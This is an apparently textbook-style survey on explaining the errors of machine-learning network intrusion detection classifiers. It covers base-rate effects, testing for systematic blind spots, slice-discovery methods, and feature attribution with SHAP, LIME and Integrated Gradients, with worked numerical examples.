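# Explaining the errors of machine-learning intrusion detection classifiers through internal analysis

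## How an intrusion detection classifier works and how it errs

An intrusion detection system is software or hardware that monitors a computer network or a single machine for signs of attack and raises an alert when it finds some. Many of these systems now contain a classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort records of activity into benign and attack. Classifiers mistake some attacks for benign activity and some benign activity for attacks. Explaining such an error means finding what in the input or the model's computation produced it. The main tools are feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to one output; surrogate models, simple and readable models that imitate the classifier; and probes, small classifiers that test what information the inner layers of a neural network contain.

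*Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)* (Neupane, Ables and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "intrusion detection" to a paper by James Anderson in the early 1980s and the first working design to Dorothy Denning a few years later. Early designers followed one of two strategies. In signature detection, experts define forbidden behaviour in advance. In anomaly detection, the system flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. A classifier trained on labelled attacks is closer to signature detection. It derives its rules from examples instead of taking them from an expert, but the examples only cover attacks that somebody has already recorded. Like signature detection, it is therefore weak against unrecorded attacks.

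### From packets to an alert

Suppose an attacker's program tries one password after another on a company's login server. Each attempt crosses the network as a series of packets. A sensor copies them, and a tool such as CICFlowMeter groups the packets of each connection into a flow, a record that summarises the exchange. Its features include how long the connection lasted, how many packets and bytes went each way, the average packet size, the gaps between packets, and how often the TCP control flags (the bits that open, acknowledge and close a connection) appeared. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) trained detectors on 82 such features per flow, after dropping the addresses, ports and timestamps because these can reveal the label.

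Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* that flow statistics discard the order of the packets and much of the variation in their sizes and timings. Two connections that differ only in those respects can produce the same row of numbers, and no classifier working from that row can separate them. Exact matches between flows with different labels seem to be rare. Zaro found 28 flows, among some 1.7 million distinct ones, whose features appeared under more than one label. Near matches are probably a more common source of error.

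The model computes a score from the features, and the score is higher the more the flow resembles attacks in the training data. A threshold turns the score into a decision. Zaro set his threshold by scoring 20,000 benign flows that he had kept out of training and choosing the value that 1% of them exceeded. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign flows. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the extreme case of a detector that calls every event an intrusion, which finds all the intrusions but also raises a false alarm on every benign event.

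Classifiers miss some attacks because of where the threshold is set, even when the score is informative. Zaro trained XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model, on data without port scans (attempts to find open services on a machine by trying many ports) and then tested it on port scans. A randomly chosen port-scan flow outscored a randomly chosen benign flow about 95% of the time, yet only 10% of the port-scan flows crossed the threshold. The rest scored above most benign flows but below the highest-scoring 1% of them.

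Flows above the threshold become alerts, which go to analysts in a security operations centre. According to Neupane and colleagues, the analysts escalate some alerts, stop attacks in progress, gather intelligence and reconstruct what happened. When an alert comes without a reason, they have to work one out from the traffic. Normally, nobody reviews flows below the threshold. An analyst may therefore review a false alarm, but a missed attack tends to surface only when someone finds the damage or when researchers run the detector on labelled data.

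### The models and the datasets

Most of the evidence on detection errors concerns tree ensembles. A decision tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the flow lasted longer than two seconds, and then outputs a score. A random forest averages the scores of many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. XGBoost and LightGBM add trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. According to *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026), tree ensembles became the usual choice for flow data because irrelevant features do them little harm and they handle mixed types of input without special treatment.

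Neural networks can take the same features. They pass a flow through successive layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers called a hidden representation. Bouke and colleagues trained four tree ensembles and three neural networks under identical conditions on four datasets, and a tree ensemble scored highest on each. It beat the best neural network by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of F1, a score that combines the share of attacks found with the share of alerts that are right (here averaged over both classes, weighted by size). The weaker networks could miss many attacks and still get a high F1. On one dataset where 93% of flows were benign, a plain multilayer network scored 0.94 but caught only 61% of the attacks.

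A newer group of networks works from raw packets. Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Network Foundation Models*, examined four of them: ET-BERT, YaTC, netFound and NetMamba. Developers first train such a network on large amounts of unlabelled traffic, typically by hiding part of the data and having the network predict it, and then fine-tune it on a smaller labelled set. Mayhoub, Foh and colleagues (2026), in *Talk Like a Packet*, used this two-stage procedure for several tasks, including traffic classification. Inputs vary by design. *NetVAD* (2026) describes netFound as representing traffic at three levels: packets, bursts of packets and whole flows. Because no expert has chosen the features, an explanation of an error starts from packet contents and headers rather than from named quantities such as duration or packet count.

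Four public datasets recur in this research:

- NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of a 1999 competition dataset, with 41 features per connection.
- CIC-IDS2017 holds five days of traffic that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity generated in a controlled network, with attacks ranging from denial of service to password guessing.
- UNSW-NB15 comes from a test range at UNSW Canberra and contains nine types of attack.
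- Kitsune, published in 2018 with a detector of the same name, consists of packet captures of attacks on a surveillance-camera network and a network of other internet-connected devices.

Bouke and colleagues list artefacts in NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15 that make some attacks unrealistically easy to separate from benign traffic. A high score on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will perform well on live traffic.

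### Missed intrusions, false alarms and the base rate

A missed intrusion, or false negative, is an attack that the classifier labels benign. A false alarm, or false positive, is benign activity that it labels an attack. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign flows that it flags.

Models with nearly the same overall score can differ considerably in these rates. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) compares detectors for internet-connected devices. On a test set with balanced classes, a single decision tree reached an F1 of 0.981, XGBoost reached 0.984, and a random forest scored close to both. The tree flagged 0.97% of benign flows, while the random forest flagged 0.23%. On a million benign flows, the tree would raise roughly 9,700 false alarms and the forest 2,300.

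How much such a difference matters depends on how rare attacks are. If 100 of a day's 1,000,000 flows are attacks, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate flags 99 of the attacks and about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign flows. About 9% of these roughly 1,100 alerts are real. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one true alert, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove about 900 false ones, and about half of the remaining alerts would be real. At the 1% false-alarm rate that Zaro used, the analysts would face about 10,000 false alarms a day.

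Stefan Axelsson first made this argument in 1999 and developed it in a journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In the article, he imagined a small installation with 100,000 events a day and two intrusions. Even if the detector caught both intrusions, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms would be real. He expected operators to stop trusting a detector well before that point. He based this on studies of people supervising power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had yet run the experiment with security staff. He also assumed the event and intrusion frequencies, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot, as long as attacks remain a tiny fraction of traffic. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate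 Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, judged that the problem still held and that people in the field still had no clear idea how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

Unlike an alert, a benign verdict is almost always correct. In the example above, only one of the 998,901 unflagged flows is an attack. This is reassuring only if misses are scattered across different kinds of traffic, because an attacker who finds a kind that the detector cannot recognise can use it for all 100 attacks.

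### One odd connection or a whole kind of attack

So whether errors are concentrated in a group of similar flows matters more than how many there are. For example, one session of the password-guessing program might run over a congested link. Its packets would arrive late, the flow's timings would resemble those of a person typing slowly, and the detector would miss it while catching thousands of other sessions from the same program. This miss is an isolated error unless the detector also misclassifies a describable group of similar flows at a raised rate.

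Zaro tested how four models handle an attack type missing from their training data. On the attack families in CIC-IDS2017 that the models had seen in training, they caught between 99.9% and 100% of flows. He treats these figures as a ceiling because flows from one attack session could land in both the training and the test data. He then removed password guessing from the training data and retrained the models. The random forest caught 57% of the password-guessing flows, XGBoost 4%, and the two neural networks 0% and 2%. This is a systematic blind spot, meaning that the classifier fails on an easily described group of flows far more often than elsewhere, for a shared cause, and keeps doing so on fresh data. Blind spots can also produce false alarms, for example if a detector flags every nightly run of a company's backup software.

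Bouke and colleagues found an even larger gap on the same dataset. Their LightGBM model missed 76 of 44,685 attacks when trained on all attack families, but it missed all 159 botnet and infiltration flows when they withheld those two families from training. The F1 score stayed above 0.998 because benign flows made up 99.9% of the test set.

A classifier can still detect an attack family that was absent from its training data. All of Zaro's models caught nearly all distributed denial-of-service flows without having trained on any, plausibly because the training data still included ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which resemble them. His random forest also caught 94% of unseen botnet flows, whereas the random forest of Bouke and colleagues caught none. Zaro used a corrected release of the dataset, withheld one family at a time and accepted roughly eight times as many false alarms, and any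 of these differences could explain the gap. Results also vary by chance. Across five runs that differed only in random sampling and initialisation, his random forest caught over 80% of unseen port scans in two runs and about a quarter of them in the other three. The attacks a classifier misses depend on the particular trained model and its threshold, so a list of the attacks in the training data is not enough to identify them.

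It is often best to leave the model alone after an isolated error, since a threshold low enough to catch one odd flow may produce thousands of extra false alarms. Fixing a blind spot requires recorded examples of the missing kind of attack, a feature that distinguishes it from benign traffic, or a second detector that works on other principles. A second detector may not help, however. Zaro also tried two anomaly detectors trained only on benign traffic, and at the same 1% false-alarm rate they caught none of the password-guessing flows.

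In these experiments, the researchers knew the cause of the failure because they had created it, but nobody has that knowledge when a deployed classifier fails. Comparing error rates between groups of similar flows can show that the classifier fails unusually often on one group, but finding the reason requires other evidence.

### What internal analysis covers

Internal analysis relates an error to what the model computed from its input, which gives an analyst possible reasons for the error. The analyst's access to the model determines how much of this analysis they can do.

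Some attribution methods need only queries, in which an analyst submits altered flows and reads the scores returned. Neupane and colleagues describe the two best known, LIME and SHAP. LIME generates variations on one flow, records the model's score for each and fits a simple surrogate model to the results. SHAP measures how the score changes as different combinations of features are present or absent, and divides the score among the features accordingly. Both work on any kind of model. An analyst can also build a surrogate of the whole classifier from queries alone.

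Other attribution methods use gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as each input changes. These methods require the network's weights, and they do not work on tree ensembles, whose scores jump when a feature crosses a split point. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that software can compute SHAP values for XGBoost exactly from the trees' structure, whereas methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs have to approximate them.

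Probes need activations, the numbers that a network's layers produce while it processes an input. Beltiukov and colleagues kept the weights of their four pretrained networks fixed, recorded the vector that the final encoder layer computed for each flow, and fitted a logistic regression to those vectors. They did this to test whether the vectors held enough information to distinguish network conditions that cannot be read from any single packet, such as the rule a sender uses to slow down when the network is congested. Tree ensembles have no hidden layers to record, so probes cannot be used on the models that did best on flow features in the comparison by Bouke and colleagues.

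## Testing whether errors are isolated or systematic

Before looking inside the model for the cause of an error, an analyst can check whether the classifier also fails on similar flows. The analyst defines a group of similar flows, compares the classifier's error rate on that group with its error rate on other flows of the same class, and repeats the comparison on fresh data. If the difference persists, the analyst then looks for a cause that the failures share. This test requires labelled flows but no access to the model's internals.

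### Comparing a group with the rest

*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which concerns medical images, defines an error attribute as a property for which, within one true class, examples that have it are misclassified much more often than examples that don't. This definition also applies to network flows, where the class is attacks for missed intrusions and benign traffic for false alarms. Including benign flows in the analysis of missed intrusions would distort the comparison, because the classifier gets nearly all of them right and a group's error rate would depend mostly on how many benign flows it contained.

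Suppose a detector misses 200 of the 10,000 attack flows in a test set, or 2%. An analyst suspects that it has trouble with slow password guessing, in which the attacker's program pauses between attempts. The detector misses 120 of the 400 such flows in the test set. If every attack flow had an independent 2% chance of being missed, it would miss about 8 of these 400, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 2.8. The actual count is 40 standard deviations higher. The detector misses only 80 of the other 9,600 attack flows (0.8%), so a slow password-guessing flow is about 36 times as likely to be missed as any other attack flow.

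The group has to include the 280 slow password-guessing flows that the detector caught. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, show why leaving out such cases is a mistake. If a model is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people, someone who collects only the other 10% could conclude that the model fails on all such pictures. An analyst can avoid this by defining the group through properties that do not depend on the classifier's output. These properties need not be among the classifier's features. For the password-guessing flows, the analyst could take the length of the pauses from the attack program's settings.

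A large test set can make even a trivial difference statistically significant. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, therefore require a group to pass two tests. They use Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal group sizes and spreads, to check whether the model's average loss (its penalty for wrong predictions) is higher in the group than outside it. They also compute an effect size,

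φ = √2 × (L₁ − L₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

where L₁ and L₂ are the average losses inside and outside the group and σ₁ and σ₂ are the corresponding standard deviations. With a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the password-guessing group has an effect size of about 0.88. By the rule of thumb that Chung and colleagues cite, 0.8 is large.

### Small groups and many comparisons

A group of 50 attack flows with 3 misses has a miss rate of 6%, three times the average, but a group of this size would have 3 or more misses about 8% of the time by chance alone. An analyst who checks 100 groups of this size should expect about eight to have 3 or more misses, even if the detector has no particular weakness on any of them.

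One remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 100 groups of 50 flows, a group would then need six misses to count as a discovery. Chung and colleagues object that this correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance and becomes too strict when there are many. They instead use alpha-investing, which starts with a set amount of tolerated error, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery.

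Retesting on fresh data is a more direct check. Each of the eight unlucky groups again has an 8% chance of showing three or more misses in 50 new flows, so on average fewer than one of them would fail again. A detector that really misses 30% of slow password guessing should miss roughly 120 of another 400 such flows. The check is weaker for small groups. If the detector's true miss rate on a group were 6%, a fresh sample of 50 would show three or more misses only 58% of the time, so the analyst cannot rule out a blind spot when a small group passes the second check.

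A perfect score on a handful of examples is weak evidence too. *ST-GAT* (2026) presents a neural network that classifies windows of traffic. The network correctly classified every window of two denial-of-service attacks, Slowloris and GoldenEye, but the test set contained only 3 Slowloris windows and 9 GoldenEye windows. The paper warns that one mistake would have changed these scores substantially. A detector that misses 63% of Slowloris windows would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

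### Counting sessions instead of flows

The standard deviation of 2.8 assumes that the flows are independent, but flows from one attack session come from the same program with the same settings and usually cross the same network path to the same target. If the detector misses one of them, it will probably miss many of the others.

In the extreme case, the detector catches or misses whole sessions. Suppose the 10,000 attack flows come from 250 sessions of 40 flows each. The 200 missed flows are then 5 missed sessions, and the slow password-guessing group has 3 missed sessions out of 10. With an average miss rate of 2%, about one in 1,200 groups of ten sessions would have three or more misses by chance. This is still good evidence if the analyst suspected slow password guessing in advance. If the analyst chose the group because it was the worst of 100, the probability that at least one group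 would look this bad by chance is about 8%.

The outcomes of flows from the same session are usually partly dependent. Survey statisticians account for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flows per session and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two flows in a session. With 40 flows per session and a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation rises from 2.8 to about 12.7, so 120 misses are about 9 standard deviations above the expected number rather than 40 standard deviations above it. Slice Finder, the tool that Chung and colleagues built around their tests, ignores this correlation, as the simple calculation does, because its t-test divides by the number of individual examples.

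An easy solution is to calculate one miss rate per session and compare those rates. If all sessions in a capture share a network and a day's traffic, it is safer to count captures instead of sessions. A benchmark may contain thousands of flows of an attack but only a few sessions, and then no calculation can establish how the detector would do on other sessions. Fresh data must also come from new sessions, which a random split of the flows does not ensure.

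### Retraining with other random seeds

A blind spot can also come from chance in training. To check this, the analyst retrains the classifier several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and sets the threshold each time to give the same false-alarm rate. If every version misses about 30% of slow password-guessing flows, the cause probably lies in the data, the features or the type of model. If only one version does, chance is a more likely cause, and averaging the scores of several versions may help. Zaro's five random forests differed widely in their results on unseen port scans, which shows how large the effect of chance can be.

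The group's miss rate matters more here than which flows are missed. One version may catch a flow that scores close to the threshold and the next may miss it, while the group's rate stays at 30%. Conversely, every version may miss the same odd flow even though it belongs to no group of similar failures. A blind spot that appears with only one seed is still dangerous if the version trained with that seed is in service.

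### Searching combinations of features

To find groups that the analyst doesn't already suspect, a program can try many group definitions. *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data* (2024) describes the simplest version, which computes the error rate for each category of a feature within one class and compares it with the class average. For flows, the categories could be destination ports or ranges of duration. This method assumes that an existing feature accounts for the failure.

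The number of candidate groups grows quickly when a group can combine several conditions. Cutting each of Zaro's 82 flow features into ten ranges would give 820 groups with one condition and 332,100 with two. Slice Finder starts with single-condition groups. It runs a significance test on those with a large enough effect size, reports those that pass, and adds conditions only to groups it has not reported. It stops once it has found the number of groups the user requested.

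Chung and colleagues tried Slice Finder on a random forest that detects credit-card fraud, using all 492 frauds in the data and an equal number of legitimate transactions. The largest of its top five groups had an effect size of 0.45 and contained 98 transactions whose values for a feature called V14 fell within a certain range. The data's publishers had anonymised the feature names, so this description did not reveal what the transactions had in common. For the same reason, a group of misclassified flows is more useful if it is defined by features that a network analyst recognises.

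Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, criticise Slice Finder for not looking inside groups it has already reported. If password guessing as a whole passed the tests, Slice Finder would not go on to ask whether the slow sessions accounted for most of the misses. Their own algorithm, SliceLine, finds the groups with the highest scores among all combinations of conditions. The score is

α(r − 1) − (1 − α)(n/s − 1),

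where r is the group's average error divided by the overall average, n is the number of examples, s is the size of the group, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. An extra condition can only make a group smaller and reduce its total error. SliceLine uses this to work out the highest score that any narrower group could reach, and it skips those that cannot make the list.

Whether SliceLine finds a blind spot depends on α. In a search over the 10,000 attack flows, slow password guessing has r = 15 and n/s = 25. It scores 12.1 with α at 0.95, but −5 with α at 0.5, the value in the published pseudocode. SliceLine returns only groups that score above zero, so the user would have to set α above about 0.63 to find this blind spot. With α at 0.5, no group can score above zero, because the score is then half of n/s times (the group's share of all errors − 1), and that share cannot exceed one.

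By default, SliceLine also ignores groups smaller than 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. Here the limit would be 100 flows, which excludes the group of 50. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that large minimum sizes, a short list of results and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely. However, a rare attack may have fewer than 100 flows in the test set, and the limit would then hide systematic errors on that attack.

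### Clustering hidden representations

Other methods look for clusters of failures without using named features. *The Spotlight* (2021) introduced a method that searches the classifier's own hidden representations for a dense region where the loss is high. The method in *Domino* (2022) groups examples that have similar representations and that the classifier gets wrong in similar ways. The representations usually come from CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions, and the method can retrieve a phrase that describes each group. Plumb and colleagues' PlaneSpot reduces the classifier's representations to two dimensions, then clusters examples using those dimensions and the classifier's confidence.

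These methods need some adaptation for intrusion detection. CLIP does not accept flows, so a Domino-style search would need a network trained on traffic instead. Tree ensembles have no hidden representations, so the search would use the original features. However, grouping examples by similarity alone is a poor way to find systematic errors. When Chung and colleagues clustered their data with k-means, which ignores errors, the average effect size of the clusters was around zero. Errors could also be grouped by their feature attributions.

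Clustering may be most useful for false alarms. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025) points out that NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017 divide attacks into types but put all benign traffic under one label. Email, streaming and downloads share that label, so an analyst has no ready-made groups for comparing false-alarm rates. The paper clusters the benign flows to obtain subclasses. For a company's own traffic, the analyst could also group benign flows by the software or machine that produced them.

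### How well discovery methods work

Plumb and colleagues tested how many blind spots these methods find by deliberately creating some. They trained 100 image classifiers to recognise squares, but gave each one to three blind spots by mislabelling chosen groups of training images, such as those containing both a square and a circle. A blind spot counted as found if the groups a method returned covered at least 80% of the blind spot's images, ignoring any group in which fewer than 80% of the images belonged to that blind spot. When the researchers repeated the experiment with photographs, all the methods did much worse, even with both thresholds lowered to 50%.

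Later studies instead measured the share of a discovered group's ten most typical examples that belong to a known error group. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, applied this measure to a public benchmark with three kinds of error group. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, applied it to four image datasets with three kinds of network.

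| Method | Blind spots found, synthetic images (Plumb and colleagues) | Blind spots found, photographs (Plumb and colleagues) | Top ten in the known group (Yu and colleagues) | Top ten in the known group (Konforti and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 29–43% | 0–25% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 36–53% | 41–86% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 18–29% | not tested |

PlaneSpot performed best in its own developers' experiments and worst in those of Yu and colleagues. Both later studies introduced a new method that beat the older ones in the study's own comparison. The method of Yu and colleagues reached 47–61%, and CB-SLICE reached 78–100%. The rankings therefore seem to depend heavily on the test. None of these studies used network traffic, so the figures are weak evidence of how many blind spots the methods would find in an intrusion detector.

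Plumb and colleagues found that the methods did worse when a model had several blind spots, often because they merged two or more into one group. This seriously limits their use on detectors, which may be weak on many kinds of attack. On the synthetic images, between 2% and 9% of the returned groups matched no planted blind spot. The researchers could not calculate this figure for photographs, because a model may have weaknesses there that nobody planted. Finding no blind spots also proves little, and *The Spotlight* states that its method cannot show that a model has no systematic errors.

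People also have to interpret the groups. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of photographs to 15 computer-science students and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. The researchers then collected new images to fit each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that kind of object. They could check 136 of the 180 descriptions. Of those based on Domino's groups, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for a random selection of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random selection was statistically significant.

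Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images shown from a group were no more reliable than average. Of these, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two methods. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats automatic discovery as a source of hypotheses to be checked on all examples that fit the description. An analyst who gets the description "slow login attempts" from a cluster of missed flows should collect every flow that fits it and run the comparison described above.

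### Where a blind spot can arise

The feature used to name a group of repeated errors may not be what causes them. In one dataset that Konforti and colleagues used, classifiers are known to do badly on land birds photographed against water, because most birds shown against water in the training data are waterbirds. Yet their network classified about 80% of these images correctly. In one cluster of failures, it had also misjudged the birds as medium-sized, which is typical of waterbirds in that dataset. Similarly, if all the slow password-guessing sessions targeted one unusual server, the server could be causing the errors rather than the pauses. The analyst could test this by comparing slow and fast sessions that target the same server.

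In *ESCAPE*, Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023) distinguish two problems in training data that cause systematic errors. Important examples, such as black cats, may be missing, or an irrelevant feature may be associated with one class, such as grass with dogs. Similarly, an intrusion detector's training data may contain no slow password guessing, or so many slow benign logins that the detector treats slowness as a sign of harmless traffic.

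To choose a repair, the analyst also needs to know where the error arises between the packets and the classifier's verdict. The five possibilities below are a working scheme for organising the search, not an established result, and more than one may apply to the same group.

- The features never record the evidence. If the attacker's program opens a new connection for each guess, every flow looks like a single failed login and the pauses fall between flows. *Cross-Layer Intrusion Detection in 5G O-RAN* (2026) describes a possible case in mobile networks. An XGBoost model labelled 29.4% of password-guessing windows benign, and the paper suggests that ten-second summaries make slow attacks and the early stages of attacks hard to recognise. It did not test this explanation. If it is right, a longer window might help, whereas retraining on the same summaries would not.
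- The hidden layers lose the evidence. The features differ between attack and benign flows, but the network computes nearly the same vector for both. Konforti and colleagues observed something close to this in a network that first identifies two handwritten digits and then adds them. It repeatedly read a 3 on the right as a 2, so the sum was wrong before the final stage began.
- The output layer ignores the evidence. In another group from the same experiment, the network identified both digits correctly but still gave the wrong sum. The combination was rare in training, and the final stage had not learned what to do with it. Konforti and colleagues could separate the two faults because their network predicts named properties as an intermediate step. Ordinary detectors have no such step, but probes can help tell lost evidence from ignored evidence.
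- The threshold is wrong. As with Zaro's port scans, the attacks outscore most benign flows but raise no alert. The analyst can detect it by comparing the group's scores with those of benign flows, and may be able to fix it by changing the threshold if the extra false alarms are tolerable.
- The label is wrong. The classifier's verdict is correct, and the error is in the test data. Label errors in benchmarks can affect whole groups of flows at once, so even a large and repeatable difference in error rates may come from the labels.

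In a tree ensemble, the second and third possibilities are the same, because the trees either use a feature effectively or do not. Checking the labels and the threshold first makes sense because it requires only the original traffic and the model's scores.

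## Attributing a single error to input features

If the label of a missed attack is right and the threshold is sensible, the analyst still has to find out why the score was so low. Feature attribution methods divide the score among the input features, which shows which of them raised it and which lowered it. SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT calculate the shares differently, but their results have the same form. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wrote it as

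g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i keeps the value it has in the flow, and 0 if its value is unknown or comes from the baseline, the reference input or data used for comparison. φ₀ is the score with no feature known, and φᵢ is the contribution of feature i. Lundberg and Lee fitted LIME and DeepLIFT into this form along with their own method, SHAP. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, include Integrated Gradients as well.

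| Method | What it needs from the model | Baseline | What the contributions sum to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Scores for mixtures of the flow and the baseline | Usually a set of flows | The flow's score minus the average baseline score |
| LIME | Scores for random variations of the flow | The values that replace dropped features | Roughly the flow's score minus a fitted constant |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients at points between the baseline and the flow | One flow | The flow's score minus the baseline's score |
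| DeepLIFT | The activation of every neuron, for the flow and for the baseline | One flow | The flow's score minus the baseline's score |

### SHAP

SHAP uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who earned them together. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the score. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

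The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's average score when only those features are known. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all d features are put in random order. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i becomes known too. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change it makes to the score over all possible orders.

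Suppose a detector uses two features, the number of failed logins and the connection rate, and raises an alert when the score reaches 0.5. It gives a slow password-guessing attack a score of 0.20, so it misses the attack.

| Known features | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Failed logins only | 0.30 |
| Connection rate only | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.20 |

If the failed logins come first, they raise the score from 0.10 to 0.30, a change of +0.20. If they come second, they raise it from 0.05 to 0.20, a change of +0.15. Their Shapley value is the average of these changes, +0.175. The connection rate changes the score by −0.05 when it comes first and by −0.10 when it comes second, so its value is −0.075. The two values add up to +0.10, the difference between the flow's score and the score with neither feature known.

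The low connection rate reduced the score, but without that reduction the score would have been 0.30 and the detector would still have missed the attack. A negative contribution is therefore not enough to explain a miss. The larger problem here may be that the failed logins raise the score too little.

The contributions also don't depend on the threshold. If the operator lowered the threshold to 0.15, the detector would catch this attack, but both Shapley values would stay the same. The contributions do change with the scale of the output, and explanation software may divide up the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of the probability p. On the logit scale, the step from 0.10 to 0.20 is +0.81 and a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.

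With two features there are four combinations to score. The 41 features of NSL-KDD have about 2.2 trillion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which works on any model, scores a sample of combinations and fits the linear form above by weighted regression. A combination with k known features gets the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of combinations of that size. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, so the fitted line has to match the average baseline score and the flow's score exactly. As a result, the contributions always add up correctly, even if the sample was too small to divide the score accurately between the features. Tree ensembles need no sampling. According to Sarpong and Commey, the running time of TreeSHAP, the exact method for trees, grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth.

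"Unknown" has two common meanings. The interventional version replaces an unknown feature with values from baseline flows, regardless of the known features. The conditional version averages only over flows that resemble the explained flow in the known features. The two can disagree when features are correlated, as packet and byte counts are. Suppose a model uses only the byte count, scoring flows with many bytes 0.5 and the rest 0.1. Suppose also that half of all flows have many bytes, and that these are exactly the flows with many packets. A flow with many bytes then scores 0.2 above average. The interventional version attributes all of this to the byte count, while the conditional version attributes 0.1 to each feature, although the model never uses the packet count.

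Researchers disagree about which version is better, partly because the interventional one can score flows that could not occur. Its advantage for finding out what a detector computed is that it always assigns zero to features the model ignores. Sarpong and Commey also consider it the natural choice for debugging.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, usually fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's scores for random variations of the input. It chooses the surrogate g that minimises

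Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g).

Here f(z) is the classifier's score for variation z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) falls as the distance D from the original input grows, at a rate the user sets with σ. A variation of a text can leave out words, but a flow always has a duration, so the analyst has to choose a replacement value, which amounts to choosing a baseline.

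If the weight halves with each feature that changes, the surrogate fitted to the four scores from the password-guessing example gives +0.167 to the failed logins and −0.083 to the connection rate, with a constant of 0.122. These add up to 0.206, slightly more than the actual score of 0.20, because the surrogate does not have to match the score of the explained flow exactly. With a very large σ, all four combinations would count equally and LIME would return the Shapley values in this example, but not in general. Lundberg and Lee showed that the usual LIME settings do not recover Shapley values.

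The user also sets the number of features in the explanation, K. LIME first selects K features with a lasso, a regression that drops weak predictors, then calculates their contributions. A feature outside the selection gets no contribution even if it affected the score. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that no linear surrogate will be faithful if the classifier is very nonlinear even close to the input. They suggest showing the user how well the surrogate fits the sampled variations. LIME runs fairly quickly, which helps an analyst with many errors to examine. Using 5,000 variations, they explained a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

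### Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

For a neural network, the simplest attribution is the gradient of the score at the input. This fails where the score is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network whose score equals its single input x up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. The score rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, but the gradient at 2 is zero. A missed attack with a score very close to 0 can lie in a similar flat region.

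Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole change in the score. Software approximates the integral with gradients at 20 to 300 points. If the contributions do not add up to the difference between the two scores, the analyst should use more points.

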